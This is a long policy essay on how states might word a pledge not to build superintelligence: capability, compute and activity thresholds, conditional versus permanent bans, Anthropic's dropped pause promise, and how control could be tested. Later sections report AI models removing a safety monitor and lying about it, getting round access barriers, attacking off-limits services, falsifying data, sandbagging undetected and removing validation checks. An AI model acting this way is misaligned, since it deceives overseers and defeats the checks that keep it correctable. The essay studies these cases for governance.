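In his essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a different test, based on whether a system combines autonomy, generality and high capability. He would allow AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, because it is highly capable but narrow and easy to control. His threshold is lower than the others, since he would also forbid AI that only equals people if it combined all three properties.

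To apply an outcome clause, officials would have to compare the system with the best people on essentially all cognitive tasks, and nobody has a list of those tasks. They could test the system on the shorter ones once training ended. Others, such as managing a company or opening up a new field of science, take people years, so officials would get evidence on them only after the system had been in use for a long time. The bill's second criterion, whether a system could disempower humanity, is even harder to apply, because inspectors can't test this directly and would have to infer the answer from simulations and narrower tests.

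Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* has a blunter objection in its subtitle: "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." This is wrong as a general rule, since in 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war. But the negotiators could describe those weapons precisely, by the injury they were designed to cause. Nobody can yet describe how a superintelligent system would be built, and an outcome clause describes only what it would achieve.

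### By measured capability

A state could instead promise that nobody under its jurisdiction will build a system that scores above a set level on a named test, such as a test of skill at hacking or designing pathogens. Developers would learn the score when training ended, or somewhat earlier if they tested copies saved during training.

The United States already has a classification of this kind for other purposes. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 tells several agencies to develop a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which models count as frontier models, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. A company can ask in advance whether a model it is still developing is likely to qualify. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test, but it would also make the test nearly useless in a pledge,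 because a rival state could not check a score on questions it may not see.

Pachocki proposed a public measure on 22 November 2026. He wants developers to agree on limits expressed partly in perplexity. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea eight days later and called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

A language model predicts the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every possible token. To calculate perplexity, engineers take a text that the model did not see in training and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities and take the exponential of the result:

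perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A perplexity of k means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely options, according to *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). Lower perplexity is better. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 2.

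Pachocki published the logarithm of this number for several OpenAI models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open mathematical problems that the company had been posing to its models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the number itself was about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the later model, and he expects the further capabilities near 2.0. Because a very large change in ability corresponds to a small change in the logarithm, a pledge would have to set its limit to the second decimal place.

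One advantage of perplexity over other capability measures is that developers can forecast it. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes how the company predicted the model's final score on its own code from much smaller models, each trained with no more than a ten-thousandth as much computing. A state could therefore require a forecast before allowing a large training run.

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses. Developers test on different texts and train on different data. Perplexity does not translate directly into ability at particular tasks, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, also makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity.

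OpenAI measured its scores on text from its internal code, which outsiders cannot inspect. Developers usually want their models to look strong, but a company trying to stay within a pledge's limit would want its model to look weak, and could do that by choosing text that is hard to predict. Rivals would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on.

### By scale of training

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of computing. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Sanders–Casar pause starts at 10^25 FLOP.

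Of the four clauses, the one on computing power can be checked earliest, because officials can estimate a training run's total before it starts by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the time. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^24 operations (FLOP) in about three days and 10^25 in about a month. Other states might also be able to track the chips.

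But FLOP measures the computation used in training, so a limit on it also catches systems that nobody fears. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Anyone can download both models. Under the proposed limit, a company could not train a new model of that size, even to translate documents or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues accept this restriction because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

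A fixed computing limit also weakens as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing a model needs to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. At the central estimate, a developer could get the same result a year later with just over a third of the computing.

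Suppose a state set its limit at 10^25 FLOP in January 2027 and the trend in training efficiency held. By January 2030, a company could stay within the limit and train a model as good as one that would have taken about 2 × 10^26 FLOP with 2027 methods, with an uncertainty range of 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27. To keep the limit equally strict, officials would have to cut it by about two-thirds every year, to around 4 × 10^23 FLOP by 2030. It would then apply to much smaller companies and perhaps some universities.

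Later models fit the estimate reasonably well. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months later, used about a fifth as much and was clearly better at mathematics and programming. The trend alone would predict a sevenfold saving over that period for equal performance.

The true rate may now be higher, because Ho and colleagues used perplexity as their score, which left out gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and their data stop before AI systems did much AI research. Pachocki wrote that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If he is right, a limit that officials revise once a year, as the American bill provides, could become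 much less effective between revisions.

### By activity

A state could promise not to use a particular method of developing AI, rather than not to build a particular kind of system. The obvious candidate is recursive self-improvement, which Casar told reporters his bill targets. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* defines it as happening "without human input".

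Those last three words would make the clause fail. A company could comply by having one employee approve each step, however little that employee understood. If drafters removed the words and forbade any use of AI in AI research, the clause would cover every laboratory whose engineers use a coding assistant. Anthropic's models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. That falls between these extremes, and drafters would need to specify whether it is too much.

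Officials enforcing a clause that restricts automated AI research would have to measure how much of the research AI systems do, including which experiments they propose, how many they run unaided and how often people overrule them. Officials could learn this before a dangerous system exists, because a laboratory has to automate its research first. But the evidence is in the company's records and in what its employees know, and a data centre running automated research looks much like one running anything else. Better algorithms do not weaken the clause as they weaken a FLOP limit, because it restricts who does the work, however much computation the work takes.

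### Knowing too late or forbidding too much

Officials can confirm that a system is superintelligent only by examining it after someone has built it. A state that pledged only to avoid that outcome would not know when to stop, and would discover that it had broken its promise only afterward. If the fears behind the pledge are justified, it might then be unable to undo the mistake.

A limit set in advance gives a company a clear place to stop, but it also forbids some harmless systems and needs constant revision. The burden varies by country. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would halt new frontier training in the United States and place no burden on most UN members.

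Some drafters combine a banned outcome with a set of limits. Scher and his three co-authors work at the institute whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's website hosts a draft treaty that takes this approach. Under Article I, states would renounce superintelligence and any activity that materially advances toward it, because nobody can be certain when further progress would produce it. Under Article II, AI work that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

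Under the presumption, inspectors only have to show that a system exceeded the limit. They don't have to prove what the developer intended or how capable the finished system would have been. Because better algorithms weaken FLOP limits, Scher and colleagues propose restricting research on them as well, which would affect scientists who own no large computers.

A single state could use the same presumption in its own pledge, promising not to build superintelligence and treating any training run above a stated FLOP limit as an attempt to build it. But the treaty leaves exceptions to an international agency, whereas under a national pledge the government would grant them to its own companies. Rivals would watch every exception and every change to the limit. Changing the limit by a rule published in advance, such as an automatic yearly cut, would look less self-serving than announcing a new number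 whenever a domestic company needed one.

Aguirre argues in Keep the Future Human that definitions of forbidden development should be "as crisp as possible". Of the four clauses, only the FLOP limit comes close to that standard, but the outcome clause is the one that describes what people fear.

### What "super intelligence" means in American documents

The US government has complicated any text that relies on the word "superintelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). Trump issued the order on 29 September, a week after announcing the change at the United Nations.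 Agencies need not rewrite older documents, and the order does not change the wording of statutes.

Trump gave the new name, "Super Intelligence", the same legal definition that Congress enacted for "artificial intelligence" in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including film recommenders. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new federal definition reflecting the abilities of the latest systems. No proposal appears to have become public by 4 December.

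An American declaration that "the United States will not build super intelligence" would now, if read literally, renounce the entire AI industry. No official would sign it, and a cautious one might reject a foreign draft containing the phrase for the same reason. The more likely mistake is the opposite one, in which foreign readers take Bessent's remarks about military "SI" as a promise about machines that surpass humanity.

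Confusion over the word "superintelligence" has already affected the debate. Trump told the General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", and Casar replied that experts warned it could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it". They were probably talking about different things. The next day Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the Security Council that Washington would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Kratsios was rejecting global governance of AI in general, but a delegate could have heard only a refusal to discuss superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

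The usage may spread. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed on the term at their September summit. China's statement still used the phrase "AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. A state that wants foreign governments to understand its pledge should describe in full what it promises not to build, "under whatever name", rather than rely on the term.

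### The four clauses applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released to selected customers on 3 September 2026, shows how much the answers can differ. ARC Prize scored it that day on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, whose hardest tier consists of research-level mathematics problems. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated the model as its first at the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

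OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing it used to train Astra, so the table's entry for scale is inferred from older models. The Vanguard USA's account of Pachocki's figures names GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not the model at 0.76, so Astra's place on the perplexity scale is unclear. The evidence for the activity clause concerns OpenAI's laboratory. The company said on 6 September that its systems could do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

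| Clause | Evidence | Would it forbid Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 under standard conditions; people can solve every puzzle | No |
| Outcome: "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks (bill summary of 3 September) | 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier | Arguably yes |
| Capability: "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI's own classification | Yes |
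| Capability: log-perplexity below 0.70 | No published score under Astra's name | Unknown |
| Scale: more than 10^25 FLOP | No published total; GPT-4 probably exceeded this in 2023 | Almost certainly yes |
| Activity: fully automated recursive self-improvement | People direct the research and often intervene | No |

Even the result on a single test can depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize ran it with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Another run used the same model with different software, and an outcome clause based on this test would have covered the model in one run but not the other.

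The bill also bans "precursor" traits, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans among them. In October, OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. Read strictly, the bill would forbid the model for this, though many weaker chatbots can also mislead their users.

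The answers would have come at very different times. A regulator with a FLOP limit could have refused permission before OpenAI began training. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking, and confirmed on 1 September, two days before release, that it had. ARC Prize published its scores on release day. The report of the lying agent came a month later, when customers were already using the model.

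## Conditional and unconditional wording

After a government decides what it will not build, it has to decide whether anything could end the pledge. Drafters have six main options, and campaigners, legislators or companies have already put most of them into words.

### Six forms of the promise

The plainest pledge is never to build superintelligence, as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Sanders said in a press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, that the bill would "permanently ban" its development.

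A state could instead promise not to build superintelligence until somebody shows that people can control it. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, gave a version of this condition in Hardin's press release for the Statement on Superintelligence, writing that AI of such power "must not be unleashed" until and unless "developers and their funders know" that it cannot escape human control. This wording leaves the judgement to developers and funders, who have the most to gain from concluding that the system can be controlled. "Unleashed" is also weaker than "built", since a company could create the system and keep it in the laboratory.

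The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" public buy-in as well as scientific consensus.

A state might also hold back only as long as its rivals do. The second version of Anthropic's safety policy had an exception of this kind. It let the company relax its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Similarly, some American opponents of a domestic pause, including people in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement, Casar told reporters, according to Roll Call.

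Companies have mostly promised restraint in steps, with safeguards due before each new level of capability. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted the usual formula: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." Under this formula, the developer delays the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

The remaining form is a pause for a set time, and the 2023 letter comes closest to it. Its signatories asked for a pause of "at least" six months, which set a minimum but no maximum. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026).

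The texts that governments and companies have signed or published since then mostly avoid all six. The 22 leaders' sentence that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" contains no "until" or "unless". OpenAI's leaders used the word "never", but only to say what they would choose if the alternative were surrendering humanity's control over its future. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, puts the condition on stopping rather than, as is usual, on building. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that developers can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". While the evidence is unclear, Amodei would therefore carry on, whereas someone who promises not to build until control is shown must wait.

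### What each form allows

When a government considers building superintelligence, the two most important facts are whether anyone has shown that people can control it and whether a rival is already building it. These give four cases, and the table shows whether each form of pledge would let the state build in each one. It includes a mixture of two forms because a government that accepts a control condition may well want an exception for rivals.

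| Form of words | Control shown, no rival building | Control shown, rival building | Control not shown, no rival building | Control not shown, rival building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | No | No |
| Not until control is shown | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Not until control is shown and the public agrees | If the public agrees | If the public agrees | No | No |
| Not unless a rival does | No | Yes | No | **Yes** |
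| Not until control is shown, unless a rival builds first | Yes | Yes | No | **Yes** |
| Step by step | Yes | Yes | No, if the text sets a threshold that high | No, if the text sets a threshold that high |
| For a fixed term | After the term | After the term | After the term | After the term |
| Build, but stop if it proves unsafe | Yes | Yes | Yes, until then | Yes, until then |

A pledge never to build superintelligence and a pledge not to build it until control is shown have the same effect today, because nobody has shown control. They would differ only if someone did. A fixed-term pledge ends on a set date whether or not control has been shown. It delays development, and its value depends on what people do with the extra time.

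A step-by-step pledge covers superintelligence only if its steps extend that far. Anthropic defined its early levels in detail but left the later ones "largely undefined" (Anthropic, 2026) because it could not yet tell which safeguards much more capable models would need. A state that copied this approach could have careful rules for the models of the next two years and no rules for superintelligence.

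### When a rival releases the state

A state adopts a pledge because it fears that somebody will build a system nobody can control, and competition makes this more likely. A reciprocity condition lets the state start building as soon as a rival does, even though neither knows how to control the result, so the pledge lapses when a race begins.

Two states with identical clauses can also release each other by mistake. Suppose that each has a 10% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has started to build, and that the errors are independent. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 19% in any one year and about 65% over five years. Once the mistaken state starts to build in response, the other has a real builder to respond to. The percentages are invented, but any clause that relies on a guess about secret work carries some risk of this error. Looser triggers raise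 the risk, because a state can be "on track" to build for years before it builds anything, and it may be running the same data centres for ordinary purposes.

Defenders of reciprocity have two good arguments. The threat to resume may deter a rival from starting. And if the rival starts anyway, a state that keeps its promise won't have prevented the disaster, and its citizens will face a foreign superintelligence without one of their own. Out of a similar fear, Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

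The deterrence argument works only if the rival fears losing the race more than it hopes to win it. The other argument depends on a second system making people safer. If neither state can control what it builds, a second system adds another chance of catastrophe. It helps only if the pledging state can control it, and in that case a pledge conditioned only on control would already let the state build it.

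If a state will sign only a reciprocal pledge, the drafter could limit which restrictions the clause lifts when a rival starts building superintelligence. The state might then be free to expand its ordinary frontier models, cut off the rival's supplies or spend more on defences, but still be barred from building superintelligence itself. This would let it respond to the rival while keeping its promise when the pressure to break it is greatest.

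### The small words

Hardin's release for the Statement on Superintelligence words its main condition in three ways that most readers would take to mean the same thing. The statement requires scientists to agree that development "will be done safely and controllably". The release's opening summary says the prohibition lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable". The institute's poll found 64% support for waiting until scientists agree that superintelligence "is" safe and controllable.

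"Will be done" is a forecast. Scientists could agree on it before anyone builds a superintelligent system, based on theory and experiments with weaker models, and they could be wrong. The alternative, "has been demonstrated", sounds stricter, but nobody can demonstrate control over a system that does not exist. Read literally, it makes a conditional pledge permanent or gives a company a reason to build the system in order to run the demonstration. A drafter could avoid this by naming what must be demonstrated and on which systems, for example that a control method has worked on every model up to a stated level.

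A condition that superintelligence "will" be built safely is also stricter than a condition that it "can" be. A laboratory might persuade everyone that a careful team could build it safely, but that would be little evidence that the least careful company would. To forecast that it will be done safely, scientists have to consider everyone who could build it if the ban were lifted.

The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary, so no government may lift the ban until they are met, but none has to lift it then. "Until" favors builders more. If a state promises not to build until an independent panel finds that people have control, a company can claim on the day of the finding that the ban is over. "Not before" suits drafters who want to keep a choice. Those who want to give companies a firm reason to invest in safety are better served by "until", though they may be unable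 to add a further condition later without breaking their promise.

The statement doesn't define "broad" consensus or "strong" buy-in with numbers. If 64% of Americans one day supported building superintelligence, supporters could call that strong buy-in, while opponents could point to the other 36%. The statement also doesn't specify whose buy-in counts, although people in other countries would live with the consequences too. A state could set its own thresholds, such as a two-thirds vote in a referendum or a panel finding with no more than one in ten members dissenting. Any threshold would be arbitrary, but the government would have chosen it before anyone knew which side it would favour. The state would also have to decide who should sit on such a panel.

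### The case for a condition

Supporters of conditional wording argue first that more governments would sign such a pledge, because they will more readily promise to wait than to renounce something for ever, and a pledge that no government signs has no effect. One reaction to the Sanders–Casar bill offers some support for this. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an American advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their ban, and asked for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported, though he may have objected to other parts of the bill.

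Advocates of an unconditional ban can reply that a vague condition attracts signatures because people can interpret it differently. Bengio, who signed the Statement on Superintelligence, described what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry, who also signed, wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If Fry is right, nobody can ever meet the condition he signed. Both men support the statement today, but they would disagree over a laboratory's claim to have met its condition.

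The next premise is that a superintelligent system under reliable control might cure diseases and end shortages that people could not end otherwise. A permanent ban would give up these benefits even after the reason for the ban had gone. Supporters of an unconditional pledge answer that narrower AI tools could deliver much of the benefit, as the Future of Life Institute itself argues, and that a later generation that had learned to control such systems could repeal the ban. The second answer partly concedes the point, because it relies on someone repealing a ban that was meant to be permanent.

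Conditional wording might also reward safety research, because a developer that solved control would be allowed to build superintelligence. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company says its step-by-step policy pushed it to develop better ways to block requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and it activated those safeguards in May 2025. But the same reward would also encourage companies to appear safe, and the company seeking it would hold most of the evidence. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic came to worry about a related incentive. Declaring that a threshold had been reached would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it.

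### The case for "never"

Advocates of unconditional wording say that a condition gives people something to argue over, and that the party most eager to build will argue hardest. Evidence about AI is often too unclear to settle the argument. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could run, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished.

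A pledge never to build superintelligence avoids disputes over whether control has been shown. Drafters who prefer a condition can reasonably object that companies would still dispute whether their systems counted as superintelligence, and Sanders and Casar have already had to change their own definition. But a state with a conditional pledge faces both disputes.

A further premise is that a pledge not to build superintelligence "until" it can be controlled implies that it eventually will be. A government that says it will wait for proof of control encourages its companies and voters to expect that proof. It may also have to allow some continued work towards superintelligence, since researchers trying to learn how to control very capable systems will ask for such systems to study. Each exception would bring the country closer to building superintelligence.

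Conditional wording does not logically presume that control is possible. If control is impossible, an honest and accurate judge will never find that anyone has achieved it, and the conditional pledge will last forever. The two wordings therefore have the same answers in the table's fourth column, and the impossibility of control is not by itself a reason to prefer "never". The danger of conditional wording is that a judge will report control where there is none, by mistake or under pressure.

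The two sides divide over that possibility. Compared with a permanent ban, a conditional pledge brings the benefits of superintelligence if a finding of control is correct, and a catastrophe if it is wrong. Suppose the catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as the benefits would be good. The condition is then worth having only if correct findings are more than a hundred times as likely as mistaken ones. People who think extinction would be far worse than that need a correspondingly more reliable judge, while those who think a mistaken release would usually be reversible can accept a less reliable one. Nobody has a sound estimate of how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the benefits, or of how much likelier correct findings are than mistaken ones.

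The calculation also assumes that both promises last. A government might abandon a permanent ban once it became hard to keep, even though a conditional ban would have given it a reason to hold on for a few more years. States have not tested this with superintelligence, but a company has tested something similar.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy that tied safeguards to its models' capabilities. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

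Anthropic's promise had an exception for rivals from the beginning, in a footnote. At first the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor recklessly heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This change came within a few years, before any threshold had forced the company to use the exception.

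Anthropic never had to rely on the exception, because on 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy. Version 3.0 contains no promise to pause. The company gave several reasons:

- Its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, as with the biology tests, and its own uncertainty made a weak case for asking others to act.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on safety had moved slowly.
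- One company could not meet the higher standards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers the strictest level of protection against theft of a model "currently not possible".
- If it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

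Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, including keeping its existing ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and has promised regular reports on the risks of its models. Williams and Freund identify a less obvious change. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals fell short, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

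The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund added that Anthropic did not correct that impression. They doubted that it would ever have paused and, on balance, preferred an honest change to a promise it would not keep. But they regretted the loss of a signal, since an actual pause would have shown outsiders that the company believed its own warnings.

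In September, Sanders's office said that AI companies had spoken of pausing if safety fell behind but that none had "taken meaningful steps to back up these words", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. That is now harder to say of Anthropic, which paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could catch up (Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The company had dropped its promise to pause releases nine months earlier. It did not stop developing models, and Amodei announced the decision in the essay in which he calls a halt to development undesirable.

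These reasons do not all apply equally to states. Where a company cannot act alone, a government could remove the obstacle by binding every company on its territory and lending them its security services, whose help RAND thinks the highest standard would require. Governments also create the political climate that Anthropic complained of. The fear of a less careful rival applies to governments at least as strongly as to companies. Ambiguous evidence is probably an even bigger problem for governments, because tests of whether a model knows dangerous biology are much simpler than tests of whether people could control a superintelligence.

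### Leaving a pledge

Anthropic's critics and defenders disagreed partly because outsiders had overlooked the terms on which the company could change its mind. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two conditions for lifting a prohibition but no rule for abandoning one. "Permanent" in the Sanders–Casar bill means only that the ban has no expiry date, since a later Congress could repeal it like any other statute. A government can withdraw a pledge however it is worded, but the wording can affect how much warning others get.

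One model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but requires it to give three months' notice and explain those events. North Korea showed how a government can get around the notice requirement. It gave notice in 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and announced in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day of notice.

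Three months would be short notice for AI, because a state with ten thousand H100 chips could complete about three training runs of 10^25 FLOP, one after another, before the notice expired. A useful withdrawal clause would therefore forbid building during the notice period and restart the period after any suspension. The drafter should also put every exception in the main text, where rivals will read it, and could require a vote in parliament before notice is given. A prime minister who wanted to leave would then have to defend the reasons in public while the ban was still in force.

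## What it would take to show that superintelligence can be controlled

A state can give up its pledge through a withdrawal clause, but a conditional pledge can also end as intended, when someone shows that people can control a superintelligent system. Nobody has such a system to examine, so the evidence has to come from weaker models, mathematics, or the design of a machine not yet built.

### Four meanings of control

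A drafter who writes "control" into a pledge could be asking for any of four properties:

- People can stop the system, including any copies of it, and it stays stopped.
- The system stays within its authorised scope, doing only what its operators have permitted.
- People can monitor it, which means seeing what it is doing, and preferably why, early enough to act.
- The system shares human aims, and would act as people want even if nobody were watching.

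*Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, draws similar distinctions. It says the researchers want AI to remain "controllable, auditable, and aligned with human values".

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A chess program stops when someone closes it and does nothing but play chess, but it doesn't share anyone's aims. A system that did share its makers' aims might still resist being shut down if running longer would serve those aims better. Investigators could read the messages that OpenAI's agents exchanged during the Hugging Face attack, but only afterward.

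*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, describes Bostrom's two classes of control methods. Capability control limits what a system can do. Engineers might isolate it, run it on poor hardware, make it depend on rewards from people, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically. Motivation selection shapes what it tries to do, for example by giving it ethical rules. A government that expects a superintelligence to escape any confinement has to rely on motivation selection, and a system's aims are the hardest of the four properties to test.

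OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some properties improved from Sol to Astra, and one got worse. Lower is better in every row.

| Meaning of control | What the test counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays within scope | Runs in which the model tries to get round a barrier, such as an access-denied error | 64% | 19% |
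| Stays within scope | Runs in which it attacks an off-limits service that testers planted beside a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| People can monitor it | Cases in which it reshapes its written reasoning on instruction | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Shares human aims | Runs in which it falsifies data labels in a simulated research task | 36 of 100 | 17 of 10,000 |

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran the last test and OpenAI ran the others. Astra would count as progress under a pledge that defined control as staying within scope, but as a step back under one that required people to be able to monitor the system. None of these tests measures whether people could stop the model if it resisted. The evidence about the model's aims is weak, because a system with very different aims from ours could also label data honestly.

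### What behavioural tests can establish

In a behavioural test, researchers put a system in a situation and record what it does, and a failure is informative straight away. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model took malicious actions, such as attacking open-source software outside the exercise. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. The tests showed that Astra can overstep its bounds in a simulation and that its failure rate can change thirtyfold with the wording of the instructions.

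A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, explains that the company cannot put a model in every possible environment and has to rely on more constrained ones. Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November that tests with a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

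OpenAI also has other AI agents use a large amount of computing power to search for failures. This is a harder test than a fixed set of tasks, because the agents can keep changing the situation until something goes wrong. The agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks and fabricating records. But how reassuring it is when a search finds nothing depends on the searcher's skill, and a superintelligence would by definition be more skilled than any human auditor.

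### Counting clean trials

Statistics can put a number on how much a clean record is worth. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in 500 trials can therefore claim only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. Apollo ran 20,000 control trials of its data-labelling task, with prompts that explained the harm false labels would do, and found no false labels. The failure rate in those trials is therefore probably below 0.015%, or about one in 6,700. To claim that a rate is probably below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one fails.

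Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. A system that made a million important decisions a day at that rate would fail about once a day. If a single failure could be irreversible, and a government would accept at most a 1% chance of any failure in a billion decisions, the failure rate would have to be below one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

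The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the testers notice every failure, and the system behaves in trials as it does in use. Three million runs of a few hundred scenarios are far from three million independent trials, because repeating the scenarios will not reveal a weakness that none of them tests. Testers may also miss failures. OpenAI found that when Astra was instructed to underperform on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing.

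### When a system recognises the test

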